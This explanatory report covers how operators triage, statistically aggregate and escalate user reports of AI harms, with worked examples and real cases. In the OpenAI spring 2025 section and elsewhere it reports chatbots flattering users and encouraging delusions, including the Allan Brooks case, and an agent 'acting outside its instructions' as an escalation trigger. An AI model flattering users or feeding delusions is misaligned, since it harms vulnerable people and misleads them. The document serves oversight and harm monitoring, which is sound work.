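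Complete forms should help the police choose, but the committee gave no figures on whether officers now find more abusers. Even a perfect form can't help them choose between two single-image reports that differ only in something the platform doesn't know. Grossman and colleagues suggest adding outside information, such as whether the uploader's internet address also appears on file-sharing networks known for CSAM. An AI developer can often find the missing information in the user's other chats, if its privacy rules allow staff to look, but charities and operators of public databases can only ask the reporter.

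### Choosing by likely harm

Fact-checkers also have to choose from far more material than they can handle. Sehat, Li and colleagues (2023) interviewed 23 of them around the world and found that they considered harm central to the choice but mostly made it case by case. Peter Cunliffe-Jones, who founded the fact-checking organisation Africa Check, has since developed a more systematic method. He examined 250 false or misleading claims and compared those that had contributed to harm with similar ones that hadn't. Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact-checking what matters*, sets out three questions, which users ask in order:

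1. **Would believing the claim leave someone with a substantially false understanding?** A report that names the wrong type of plane in a crash would not. A report that a living person has died would.
2. **Do enough people believe it to cause a particular harm?** One believer was enough for an attack on a Washington restaurant that a conspiracy theory had linked to child abuse. A damaging boycott takes thousands. A few harms require no belief at all, such as the distress of a traumatised person who becomes the subject of a false story.
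3. **Can those who believe it act on it, and do they want to?** They might act now, or later if the claim keeps circulating.

Africa Check, the news agency AFP and the British charity Full Fact tried the method for six months in 2024. They used seven questions to choose claims and another 14 after checking them, and reviewed 100 false claims in all. Two doctoral researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison studied the trial. They found that the first seven questions helped fact-checkers notice harms they had missed and quickly drop trivial claims, according to *Trial finds predictive model helps fact-checkers identify false claims*, published by the University of Westminster research institute CAMRI. Fact-checkers in the Middle East have since tried the method too.

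These results show that users found the method helpful, but not that its predictions were right. Cunliffe-Jones still wants independent researchers to compare the predictions with what happened. French and British authorities are investigating the consequences of two of the claims rated potentially harmful in the trial, which is encouraging, but two cases are too few to estimate an error rate. The Wisconsin researchers also warned that people might apply the questions differently from one another.

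For AI reports, the second question is the most useful. One person can die after following bad advice about a medicine, but a slanted answer about a candidate needs a large audience to change an election. The number of people exposed should therefore count for less when one person could be severely harmed.

Large platforms put more weight on reach. Meta has described ranking posts for human review by severity, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break its rules. Private chats don't spread, so the nearest equivalent for a chatbot is the number of users who would get the same answer. The likelihood of a violation is also a poor guide when the rules have gaps. The kind of flattery that fed Allan Brooks's delusion might break no clear rule, and a report about it would then be ranked at the bottom.

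Software security has a more standardised method, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which scores a weakness from 0 to 10 using fixed questions such as whether an attacker needs a password and how much data they could read or change. This makes scores easier to compare than free judgements of harm. But the basic score is the same however many people use the software, and it doesn't reflect whether someone is in immediate danger. Carnegie Mellon's CERT/CC helped develop an alternative that replaces the score with a decision tree, in which each branch ends in an instruction ranging from "defer" to "immediate".

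### A ranking rule for AI reports

A rule for AI reports can combine these ideas by scoring each case from 1 to 4 on five factors:

| Factor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity for the worst-affected person | Annoyance | Distress or a small loss | Serious injury, abuse or ruin | Death |
| Immediacy | No sign of coming harm | Within weeks | Within days | Now |
| Number exposed | One person | Up to a thousand | Up to a million | More |
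| Reversibility | Easy to undo | Mostly reversible | Partly reversible | Permanent |
| Repeatability | Happened once | Sometimes | Often | Every time |

Here are five invented reports and their scores, in the same order as the factors above:

| | Report | Scores | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "My brother plans to kill himself tonight and the chatbot is helping him." | 4, 4, 1, 4, 1 | 64 |
| B | "A man at work used this app to make nude pictures of me and two colleagues, and he's posting them." | 3, 4, 2, 4, 3 | 288 |
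| C | "It gives everyone the wrong tax deadline. The real one is in two days." | 2, 3, 4, 2, 4 | 192 |
| D | "Last year, a version you've since withdrawn gave me part of a recipe for a poison." | 4, 1, 2, 4, 1 | 32 |
| E | "It insults anyone who asks about football." | 1, 4, 4, 1, 4 | 64 |

Ranking by the product puts B first and C second. Report A, about a man who may die tonight, ties with report E, about insulted football fans, because A affects only one person and the failure has happened only once.

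An alternative is to rank reports by severity class and use the other factors only to break ties. The order is then A, D, B, C, E. A is now first, but a reviewer would read about a withdrawn model while someone is still posting the pictures in B.

Changing the numbers can fix the ranking that multiplication produces. If each step in severity counts ten times as much as the last (1, 10, 100, 1,000), A scores 16,000, B 9,600, D 8,000, C 960 and E 64. That order is reasonable, but nothing justifies a factor of ten over a factor of three or thirty. If the operator also replaces the 1-to-4 score for people exposed with the actual number, and a million people are exposed to E, then E scores 16 million and ranks above A again. The original scores only show order, but multiplying them treats a 4 as exactly twice as bad as a 2, which nobody has established.

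A better rule uses classes based on both severity and immediacy, and multiplies only where a mistake is less costly:

1. **Read now:** severity and immediacy are both 3 or 4. The number exposed and repeatability don't matter. The most severe cases come first, then the most immediate, then the hardest to reverse.
2. **Read today:** all other cases with a severity of 3 or 4, plus those with a severity of 2 that score at least 3 for both immediacy and number exposed. Reviewers take them in order of their product.
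3. **Read in turn:** everything else, also by product, but each case moves up the longer it waits.

This gives the order A, B, C, D, E. Repeatability still matters in the lower classes, because anyone can exploit a failure that occurs every time, and engineers can quickly test a fix for it. In the first class, trying to reproduce the failure would only delay help.

If a report's severity or immediacy is unknown, a reviewer should take a quick look or the form should ask one more question. The blank field should not count as a 1. The CyberTipline's reports looked minor partly because so much information was missing from them. A case that contains several reports should take the highest severity and the highest immediacy among them, so that milder reports don't lower the score of a case that includes a hospital admission.

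The class boundaries are judgements that nobody has tested. Before using the rule, an operator could have two reviewers separately classify the same 50 reports and check how often they agree. If they often disagree, the definitions need more examples.

### What a 95% accurate classifier does

Reviewers can't score thousands of reports before deciding which to read, so software usually does the first sort. Suppose 20,000 reports arrive in a month and 0.5% are urgent. This is a plausible share, since NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts about 1 report in 400 as urgent. Suppose also that a *classifier*, a program that sorts items into categories, is right about 95% of urgent reports and 95% of the rest:

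| | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 995 | 1,090 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 18,905 | 18,910 |
| Total | 100 | 19,900 | 20,000 |

The classifier catches 95 of the 100 urgent reports, but more than nine in ten of its flags are false alarms. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, depends on how rare urgent reports are:

precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

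Here *r* is the share of urgent reports that the classifier catches (its recall), *f* is the share of other reports that it wrongly flags, and *b* is the *base rate*, the share of all reports that are urgent. With *r* = 0.95, *f* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.005, precision is 8.7%.

This classifier is still useful for deciding what to read first. At three minutes per report, reviewers need about 55 hours to read the flagged reports, compared with 1,000 hours for all 20,000. But its 995 false alarms would make it a poor basis for suspending accounts or calling the police automatically. Reducing *f* from 5% to 1% would cut them to 199 and raise precision to 32%.

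In 2025, Amazon scanned public web data for known CSAM before using the data to train AI models, and sent NCMEC 1,098,047 automated reports without anyone checking them first. When people later reviewed the reports, only 4,376 were genuine, and Amazon (2026) withdrew the other 99.6%. Its letter doesn't give the number of files scanned, so outsiders can't calculate the error rate. If Amazon scanned ten billion files, wrongly flagging about one in 9,000 would have produced this result. Amazon now has people confirm what the scan finds before sending a report.

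### The five missed reports

The five urgent reports that the classifier missed are among 18,910 low-priority reports. One option is to lower the classifier's threshold for flagging a report. Suppose it then catches 99 urgent reports but wrongly flags 20% of the rest. Reviewers would have 4,079 flagged reports to read instead of 1,090, and would find four more urgent ones. Each additional urgent report would take about 750 extra reports, or 37 hours of reading, to find. If the urgent reports are about suicide, this may well be worth it, provided that the extra reading doesn't delay the other 95.

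Reviewers could also read a random sample of the low-priority queue. A sample of 500 has only about a one in eight chance of including any of the five. For a 95% chance, reviewers would have to read about 8,500 reports. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to rescue individual people, but reviewers can use it to check whether the classifier is missing far more than expected.

One small sample isn't enough even for that. When a sample of *n* reports contains no urgent ones, the true share could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. For a sample of 500, this is 0.6%, or 113 urgent reports in the queue, which is more than the classifier caught. If reviewers read 500 reports a month for six months and find no urgent ones, the limit falls to 0.1%, or about 19 a month. This assumes that the classifier and the mix of reports don't change during those six months.

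A sample also gives the classifier better training data. If reviewers open only flagged reports, the training data will never include the harmful ones the classifier missed. Police have the same problem with CyberTipline reports. To find out how many ordinary-looking ones conceal an abuser, they would have to fully investigate a random selection, which could take months. Reading an AI conversation usually takes minutes, so AI developers have less excuse for not checking a sample.

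Part of the sample can focus on reports the classifier is likely to misjudge, such as those just below the threshold, short messages with long conversations attached, and reports in languages in which it has had little training. Reviewers should keep these reports separate from the random part of the sample when they estimate how many urgent reports the classifier misses.

Some measures help the five people without anyone having to identify them first. If a reporter chooses "someone is in danger now", the report should go straight to a person, whatever the classifier's result. Everyone else can get an immediate message with emergency numbers and a simple way to reply that the matter is urgent. A maximum waiting time ensures that someone reads every report. A developer can also use a second signal, such as its existing monitoring of chats for signs of self-harm. If that signal caught 60% of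 urgent cases and its mistakes were independent of the classifier's, the expected number of missed reports would fall from five to two. The real gain would probably be smaller, because both systems are likely to miss people who describe their distress indirectly.

The sample should include the general support inbox as well as the safety queue. Brooks's report went to support, so a sample of the safety queue alone would not have included it.

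## Finding patterns that no single report proves

Flattery, bias and the encouragement of delusions often become visible only when someone compares many reports. Most reviewers wouldn't act on a single report of a chatbot overpraising a business plan, and a bank may have had a good reason to refuse a particular loan. Reading the most urgent reports first won't reveal a harm that looks trivial in each individual report.

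### What OpenAI knew in spring 2025

In March 2025, OpenAI's executives received emails about strange conversations with ChatGPT. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the emails put the new behaviour "on our radar". But the company couldn't tell how common it was. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and nobody was yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

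In April, OpenAI tried several candidate updates on small groups of users. The one it chose got better ratings, and people who had it were more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the update felt off. OpenAI released it anyway on 24 and 25 April, and was restoring the previous version by 28 April.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to this failure twice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added them to the reward signals used in training, and believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. The ratings then helped the update pass its trial. If people enjoy flattery, collecting more of their ratings won't reveal that flattery is the problem.

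| Signal | Who had it | What it suggested |
|---|---|---|
| March emails | Altman and other executives | Some users believed ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe |
| Ratings and return visits | Product staff | Users liked the April update |
| Hands-on testing | The team responsible for tone | The update flattered people too much |
| A study with MIT | Safety researchers | The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average |
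| Posts on X and Reddit | Anyone who looked | Flattery was widespread, and a few people had severe delusions |
| Messages such as Allan Brooks's | Support staff | Some users had come to psychological harm |

The MIT study surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. It can't show whether heavy use made people unwell or whether unwell people used ChatGPT more. Either explanation should have worried a company that judged an update partly by how often people came back.

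According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI began to connect the evidence after the update had failed in public. By then it had the study, the online posts and the emails. The update it withdrew was only part of the problem. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too flattering, and the version OpenAI restored was one of them. Brooks's delusion developed in May, after the rollback.

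*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* suggests that public complaints on X about ChatGPT's flattery worked quickly because likes and reposts gave a rough count of how many people had the same problem. Reddit threads about ChatGPT and "spiritual delusions" appeared at about the same time, but they consisted of individual stories and had led to no comparable public action when the paper came out in June 2025. The paper acknowledges that delusions were also harder to fix. Many serious failures are also harder to turn into a funny screenshot than flattery is.

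Software can search for less popular complaints. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) describes a system that sorts social media posts about AI harms. It can detect a new kind of harm as soon as people post about it publicly, but it misses harms that people are too ashamed to share.

### Aggregated individual reporting

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* proposes a permanent reporting process that doesn't depend on complaints going viral. In *aggregated individual reporting*, people affected by one AI system report their experiences, an administrator combines the reports over time to evaluate that system, and certain results lead to action.

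The people affected can include users' relatives. This matters for delusions, because a user in the middle of one may be delighted with the chatbot. Including relatives is also the main difference from counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The paper gives the example of a hospital that collects reports about software for writing up appointments. A doctor who finds one error can correct it. If the reports show repeated errors in visits about pregnancy complications, the hospital can warn its maternity staff and tell the developer.

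Many complaint systems handle reports individually but never look for patterns across them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond. Academics later found worrying trends in the complaints as a whole, but according to the paper, no enforcement or legislation is known to have come from them. By contrast, staff at VAERS, the US system for reporting vaccine side effects, look for side effects that people report unusually often with a particular vaccine.

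A developer that runs such a system for its own product can act on the results immediately, but it can also withhold embarrassing findings. An outside organisation is free to publish what it finds.

### A test to run after every report

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a statistical test. The test checks whether a group makes up a much larger share of reports than of the system's users. The paper's examples use demographic groups, but a developer could use model versions as the groups instead.

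Let μ₀ be the group's share of all users and μ its share of reports. The operator chooses β, the degree of over-representation it will tolerate. The *null hypothesis*, which the test assumes until the evidence is strong enough to reject it, is:

μ ≤ β × μ₀

A group can be over-represented because it suffers more harm or because it reports more of the harm it suffers. The test therefore needs an assumption about reporting rates. Divide the number of reports by the number of harms, and suppose that this ratio is at most *b* times as high for the group as for everyone. If the test rejects the null hypothesis, then:

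group's rate of harm / average rate of harm ≥ β / b

With β = 1.75 and *b* = 1.25, the group suffers harm at least 1.4 times as often as average. The operator can't determine *b* from the reports, so it has to estimate *b* from other information or say openly that the value is a guess.

An ordinary statistical test assumes that someone looks at the data once. If staff repeat it after every report, chance alone will sooner or later produce an alarm. A *sequential test* allows for repeated looks. The version that did best overall works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis. A score starts at 1, and each new report multiplies it by:

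1 + λ × (x − β × μ₀)

Here *x* is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 otherwise. The software sets the stake λ, which is between 0 and 1, from earlier reports before it processes the new one. The *stopping rule* is to raise an alarm when the score reaches the number of groups divided by α, the acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm.

Suppose a new model version handles 20% of conversations, and the developer wants to know if it produces more than twice its share of reports of the model encouraging delusions. Under the null hypothesis, at most 40% of these reports concern the new version. With a fixed stake of 0.5, each report about the new version multiplies the score by 1.3, and each report about another version multiplies it by 0.8. If the true share is exactly 40%, the average multiplier is 0.4 × 1.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 1, so the score isn't expected to grow. If the true share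 is 70%, the score reaches 20, the alarm threshold for one group at an α of 5%, after about 26 reports.

The guarantee in its simple form assumes that reports arrive independently. Thirty friends who report on the same evening break that assumption.

### What the test found on real data

Dai and colleagues ran the test on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, and set β to 2 and α to 10%. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Later studies found that these two groups were most at risk.

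The researchers already knew which condition to look for and examined only reports that mentioned myocarditis. In 2021, doctors first had to notice it in individual patients. OpenAI was at that earlier stage in March 2025. Somebody had to read the odd emails and decide that they belonged to one category before any software could count reports of OpenAI's models encouraging delusions. Clustering software can suggest new categories, but a person has to accept one before the counting can begin.

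In the second, harder trial, the researchers took 2019 data on about 183,000 people whom three large American lenders had refused a mortgage, and looked for groups in which people with healthy finances were refused unusually often. Nobody had filed reports, so the researchers simulated them under different assumptions about who would complain.

| Who is most likely to report | β | Reports before the first alarm (average) | True rate of harm in the flagged group, compared with average |
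|---|---|---|---|
| People with healthy finances | 1.2 | 638 | 1.70 |
| People with poor finances | 1.2 | 403 | 1.65 |
| People with healthy finances | 1.8 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| People with poor finances | 1.8 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

When the wrong people complained, the method flagged a group sooner, but that group was less severely harmed. With a higher β, it found worse cases but took a very long time. Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a small β and increasing it, which requires no new data.

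In the simulations where people with poor finances reported most, one group filed 2.7 times as many reports per harm as average. With β = 1.8, the formula then guarantees only that the group's rate of harm was at least 1.8 / 2.7 = 0.67 times the average, so the flagged group might have been harmed less often than everyone else. The researchers could rule this out only because they had the full data, so an alarm by itself is only a reason to investigate.

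### The proportional reporting ratio

The sequential test requires each group's share of use, which a charity or regulator often won't know. Drug-safety researchers have the same problem because their side-effect databases don't record how many people take each drug, so they compare reports with other reports instead.

Suppose an operator has 5,500 reports about one chatbot:

| | Mention self-harm | Don't mention it | Total |
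|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 40 | 460 | 500 |
| Other versions | 100 | 4,900 | 5,000 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) divides the share of self-harm reports for the new version by the share for the others:

PRR = (40 / 500) / (100 / 5,000) = 8% / 2% = 4

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.8 to 5.7, so chance is an unlikely explanation. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* uses typical criteria for a signal: a ratio of at least 2, at least three cases, an interval entirely above 1, and a chi-squared value (a measure of how far the counts differ from what chance would produce) of at least 4. Here chi-squared is about 66. Even with these criteria, an operator who compares 20 versions on 50 kinds of harm makes 1,000 comparisons and will get some false signals. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with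 Anti-MRSA Agents* adds a correction for multiple comparisons.

The ratio is based on total reports, not total conversations, so it doesn't mean that the new version is four times as dangerous. Suppose the new version also had a broken login page, which brought in another 1,500 complaints. Self-harm would then make up 40 of 2,000 reports, or 2%, and the ratio would be 1. Fixing the login page would raise the ratio to 4 without changing any answers about self-harm. It is therefore better to leave complaints about accounts and bills out of the totals.

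### Other ways to get a ratio of 4

Press coverage can produce the same table. Without publicity, the new version might receive 470 reports, 10 of them about self-harm, close to the usual 2%. If a newspaper then covers a death linked to the chatbot, and 30 more people submit reports about self-harm answers that they would not otherwise have sent, the operator has 40 self-harm reports out of 500.

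A new report button can also raise the count for one category without changing the total. If its menu includes "self-harm", 30 people who would have chosen "other" may choose "self-harm" instead. The self-harm count then rises from 10 to 40, while the total stays at 500 reports.

Differences between users may also explain a pattern. *Disproportionality Analysis From World Health Organization Data on Semaglutide, Liraglutide, and Suicidality* found a signal for suicidal thoughts with semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic and Wegovy. The signal disappeared when the researchers excluded reports that also listed an antidepressant. The drug may affect people with depression differently, or they may have more suicidal thoughts whether or not they take it. Reports about a model version could be hard to interpret for the same reason if a companionship app adopts it.

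| Explanation | Self-harm share for older versions in the same weeks | The same conversations, repeated on both versions |
|---|---|---|
| The new version is worse | Stays near 2% | The new version fails more often |
| Press coverage | Usually rises too | No difference |
| New report button | Rises only where the button appears | No difference |
| Different users | Stays near 2% | No difference |

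Testers can separate the first explanation from the other three by repeating the conversations, if they make enough attempts and include long conversations. A developer can also move a random half of users back to the old version for a few weeks and give everyone the same report button. Both halves then read the same news and include the same kinds of people, so a lasting difference in reports per conversation suggests that the model is the cause. If the suspected harm is suicide, the developer should withdraw the new version first and run the comparison in the laboratory.

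Outsiders can't do either of these things with a hosted model that the developer has replaced, but they can check dates. *Semaglutide and Panic Attacks* (Melamed, Parsi‐Zahabi and colleagues, 2026) did this with the US drug-safety database. Compared with dulaglutide, a similar drug, semaglutide had a reporting odds ratio of 5.08 (this measure is close to the PRR when an event is rare). Adjusting for age, sex and the reason for taking the drug lowered the ratio to 2.82. When only reports from before European regulators opened a safety review in July 2023 were counted, the adjusted ratio was 1.38.

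The confidence interval for the earlier reports ran from 0.69 to 2.75, so those reports alone can't rule out a real effect. But panic attacks rose from 6.7 per 10,000 semaglutide reports in 2018–2022 to 42 per 10,000 in 2023–2024, while clinical trials and comparative studies showed no consistent increase. Publicity is the more likely explanation for most of the signal.

These checks depend on fields planned in advance. *Reporting patterns of suicide- and self-injury-related events involving liraglutide, semaglutide, and tirzepatide* (Scavone, Cerasuolo and colleagues, 2026) started with 76,847 European reports and had to drop 31,243 because nobody had recorded why the patient took the drug. For AI reports, the fields already needed for grouping cover most of what these checks require, but the operator should also keep its own log of press stories, model updates and changes to the form.

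### Whether a harm is growing

To tell whether a harm is becoming more common, an operator also needs to know how much people use the system. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, estimated how often chatbots in the United States encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. In the OECD's news monitor, matching entries rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained from 2024 and three from 2025.

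They then combined OpenAI's published figures with estimates of chatbot use. Conversations in which people sought support about suicide or self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million, and bad responses rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. The share of conversations that went badly therefore fell from 60% to about 33%, while the number rose by two thirds. An engineer could take the lower share as progress, but a crisis helpline should prepare for more calls because the number rose.

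The estimate assumes that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT, which is a big assumption for companion apps popular with teenagers. The researchers gave only a 59% probability to their conclusion that use was growing while harm per conversation fell.

News counts can be poor even at showing when a problem gets worse. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the monthly totals of these reports with those of self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, which come from media reports. The correlation was 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Allowing for delays of up to six months didn't raise the correlation much.

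Mandatory reports give steadier counts than voluntary ones, but a broad duty to report produces many poor-quality reports. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting with a legal duty that covers only narrowly defined, severe events, and leaving less severe harms to voluntary reports. An operator that receives both kinds should analyse them separately, because a change in the proportion of each could be mistaken for a change in the harm.

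Under this division, reporting harms that show only in aggregate would be almost entirely voluntary, because no single flattering conversation counts as severe. A regulator could address this by requiring developers to report the pattern itself. Once a developer's own test raised an alarm about its model encouraging delusions, the developer would have to disclose the alarm within a fixed time, along with the reporting rates it had assumed.

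## Escalating to experts, police and regulators

A reviewer can see that a report about a medicine is urgent without knowing whether the dose would be lethal. An expert then has to assess it, and a few cases must also go to the police or a regulator. Two groups that examine suspected deepfakes (recordings of real people made or altered with AI) have published accounts of how they pass cases to experts.

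### How two deepfake teams escalate

India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit opened a WhatsApp tipline in March 2024, less than a month before voting began in the national election. Its head, Pamposh Raina, in *Year of elections*, describes four steps:

1. A bot asks the sender for the suspicious audio or video and offers short lessons on spotting fakes in four languages.
2. Staff review the file. If they suspect any use of AI, they run it through several detection tools.
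3. If at least three tools indicate AI manipulation, staff send the file to outside forensic experts.
4. The unit writes a report on the result, publishes it and sends it to the person who submitted the file. It includes relevant fact-checks from its 12 partner media organisations.

The unit also contacts AI companies. Its referrals led ElevenLabs, which makes voice-generation software, to ban a series of users who had spread misinformation with the software. This is a rare documented case of a public tipline getting an AI developer to act, although banning users stops only those who are caught and does not change the software.

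The effect of the three-tool rule depends on how many tools the unit runs, which Raina doesn't specify. Suppose each tool flags 70% of fakes and 10% of genuine recordings, and the tools err independently. With five tools, at least three will flag 84% of fakes and 0.9% of genuine recordings. With ten tools, at least three will flag almost every fake, but also 7% of genuine recordings. A team that adds tools should therefore raise the number that must agree. Real tools don't fail independently, since a noisy recording can mislead several at once. Tattle's *What is the DAU* (2026), written after work to prepare the unit's data for public release, notes that tools can also contradict each other.

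The rule also means experts see only the files the tools flag as suspicious. A pipeline for AI reports would have the same gap if it escalated only what a classifier flagged, so reviewers need permission to escalate a case simply because it worries them.

The human rights organisation WITNESS launched its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force in March 2023. The force takes some of the hardest cases from journalists, fact-checkers and human rights groups and passes them to outside specialists, who use their own judgement (WITNESS, *Expression of interest*). More than one team may examine the same file with different methods. When a recording seemed to show a Bolivian businessman discussing his influence over the media, one team generated a fake of his voice and compared it with the recording (Wojciak and anlen, 2025, *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*).

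When experts analyze the same item separately, some of their findings will conflict. Detection tools gave contradictory results on a photo of a Ukrainian soldier supposedly making a Nazi salute, and analysts had to settle the question by hand. In a third of all cases, experts used methods besides AI detection, such as checking file metadata or related accounts (WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED*). Experts also overruled a tool that had flagged a video from a Georgian court case as AI-made. Somebody had blurred parts of the video and drawn a red circle to highlight something.

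Some of the files are genuine. A Spanish linguist helped confirm that a recording of Bolivia's former president Evo Morales was authentic, partly from the rhythm of his speech. Wojciak and anlen point out that authenticity is much harder to prove than manipulation. In another case, fact-checkers wanted to know whether a recording of a Georgian cleric was AI-generated and whether he was the speaker. Finding no trace of AI answers only the first question, because a recording of a human impersonator would show no trace either.

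Neither team's account helps much with planning a budget. Raina mentions "hundreds" of different audio and video files in the first few months, but no turnaround time. WITNESS's overview gives percentages without the number of cases, the time they took or the share that proved authentic. In the Force's pilot, about 40 experts analysed dozens of clips and investigated six high-impact cases in depth, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). That ratio suggests the service is suited to exceptional cases. A developer with thousands of reports a month would need a much quicker route for most of them.

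The two teams spend most of their effort on determining whether AI made something. People rarely dispute this in reports about a chatbot, and the expert has to judge how dangerous the answer is. In many reports about images, it also matters little whether the image is real. A woman whose colleague is posting nude pictures of her needs them taken down whether they are real or fake.

A second opinion is useful mainly when a mistake would be serious. Suppose two clinicians each miss 20% of dangerous answers and wrongly object to 10% of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent. If the developer acts when either objects, it misses only 4% of dangerous answers but also acts on 19% of safe ones. The extra false alarms are acceptable if the action is a temporary warning on medicine questions, but not if it is calling the police. Each expert should give an opinion before seeing the other's, and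 the case record should keep both.

### An escalation table for AI reports

The table below adapts these procedures for a developer. Its time limits are untested judgements, and they are shortest where the harm continues during the expert's review.

| Trigger | Expert | Time limit | Who may act without waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice, or signs of delusion, self-harm or an eating disorder, with no immediate danger | Clinician | 24 hours | Any reviewer can send the reporter prewritten safety advice. The engineer on duty can add a warning to similar answers. |
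| Possible sexual material involving a child | Child-safety specialist | 1 hour | Any reviewer can lock the record without opening the file. |
| Usable instructions for a biological, chemical, nuclear or explosive weapon | Weapons specialist | 4 hours | The safety lead on duty can block similar requests. |
| Stolen data, a hijacked account or an AI agent acting outside its instructions | Security engineer | 1 hour | The engineer on duty can stop the agent and cancel its passwords, after saving the logs if that causes no delay. |
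| Content whose danger depends on a language, local politics or ethnic tension | Regional specialist | 24 hours, or 4 if violence seems possible | Any reviewer can hide published content until the specialist answers. |
| Intimate images of an identifiable adult | Image-abuse specialist | 2 hours | Any reviewer can hide the images on the developer's own service. |

The time limit starts when the report arrives, rather than when a reviewer opens it, so that it includes time spent in the queue. If the expert misses the deadline, the software should send the case to a named deputy and leave any temporary measure in place, so that the expert's absence doesn't determine the outcome.

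In the last column, more people have permission to take actions that are easy to undo. A reviewer can restore a hidden picture, and a warning on medicine questions annoys users but harms few of them. Permanent bans, public statements and reports to the police are hard to take back, so they need a specialist or a trained duty manager. An operator should write these permissions down in advance, because a night-shift reviewer who is unsure whether she may switch off an agent will probably wait until morning.

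Experts need a precise question, such as "Could an adult who followed this advice die?" rather than "Is this bad?", so that they can give a definite answer instead of an essay. They also need a way to record that they can't tell. WITNESS's experts sometimes didn't know the local language and had to rely on the tools' results, so they couldn't spot errors. If a regional specialist is in the same position, the case should go to someone else rather than come back marked "no problem found".

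Escalation should limit how much harmful material some experts see. A weapons specialist has to read the instructions a chatbot produced, but nobody else needs a copy in the case record, and no reviewer should test whether they work. The same specialist can decide whether to alert other developers. Wojciak and anlen describe a human rights group's footage that was so graphic that some experts chose not to watch it and used only the tools' results, and several tools happened to agree. A pipeline should let an expert decline a case without explaining why, and have a second person ready to take it.

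A charity or a public database can use the first three columns but has fewer options in the fourth. It can't change the model or stop an agent, so its quickest step is to contact the developer's on-call staff. It should get a telephone number or an address for them in advance.

### When someone may die

Reports that someone may be about to die need a separate procedure that skips the queue for expert review. In the invented report from someone whose brother plans to kill himself tonight with a chatbot's help, the reviewer should first ask whether the reporter is with him or can reach him, and give the local emergency number. Investigating the chatbot can wait until tomorrow. The reporter probably knows the brother's address, which the developer may not have.

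If the reporter doesn't answer, a trained reviewer should be able to contact emergency services without a manager's approval. A colleague can check the decision at the same time, but the call shouldn't wait for that check. The reviewer passes on the person's name and location, the time and time zone of the messages, the exact words on both sides of the conversation, and what the company doesn't know. For someone who is suicidal, an ambulance or a mental health crisis team, if available, is a better first choice than the police, because an unexpected police visit can frighten a person in crisis.

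A clinician and a privacy lawyer should review every such call the next day, including those that turned out to be unnecessary. They should look for mistakes in the procedure rather than blame the person who called, because someone who expects punishment for a reasonable false alarm will hesitate the next time.

### OpenAI's police rule and the Tumbler Ridge account

Threats against other people are harder to handle, because the person at risk may not know about the threat and the company may be the only one that does. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes OpenAI's process. Software flags a conversation, and trained staff read it in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the account or pass the case on for a deeper investigation with structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Mental health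 and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

An earlier version of this rule failed in Canada. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of a person in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Staff reviewed the account, and the company banned it but didn't tell the police. On 10 February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people, five of them students at the local school. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported the ban eleven days later.

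In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), explained the decision by saying that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning". The province of British Columbia disputes this in a complaint filed in a California court in September. It alleges that reviewers identified a credible risk and recommended telling the police, but that the company's leaders declined. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, stresses that no court has tested these claims. OpenAI has not yet responded to their substance.

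The two versions suggest different fixes. If the reviewers found nothing imminent, the criteria were too narrow. If leaders overruled them, the wrong people made the final decision, and looser criteria might not have helped. An operator can guard against the second problem by letting a trained reviewer's recommendation stand unless someone overrules it in writing, with a reason.

According to the letter, the criteria no longer require a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. OpenAI also promised a direct contact point for Canadian police, referrals to local sources of help, and regular checks on the thresholds its software uses. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the banned account if it found it today.

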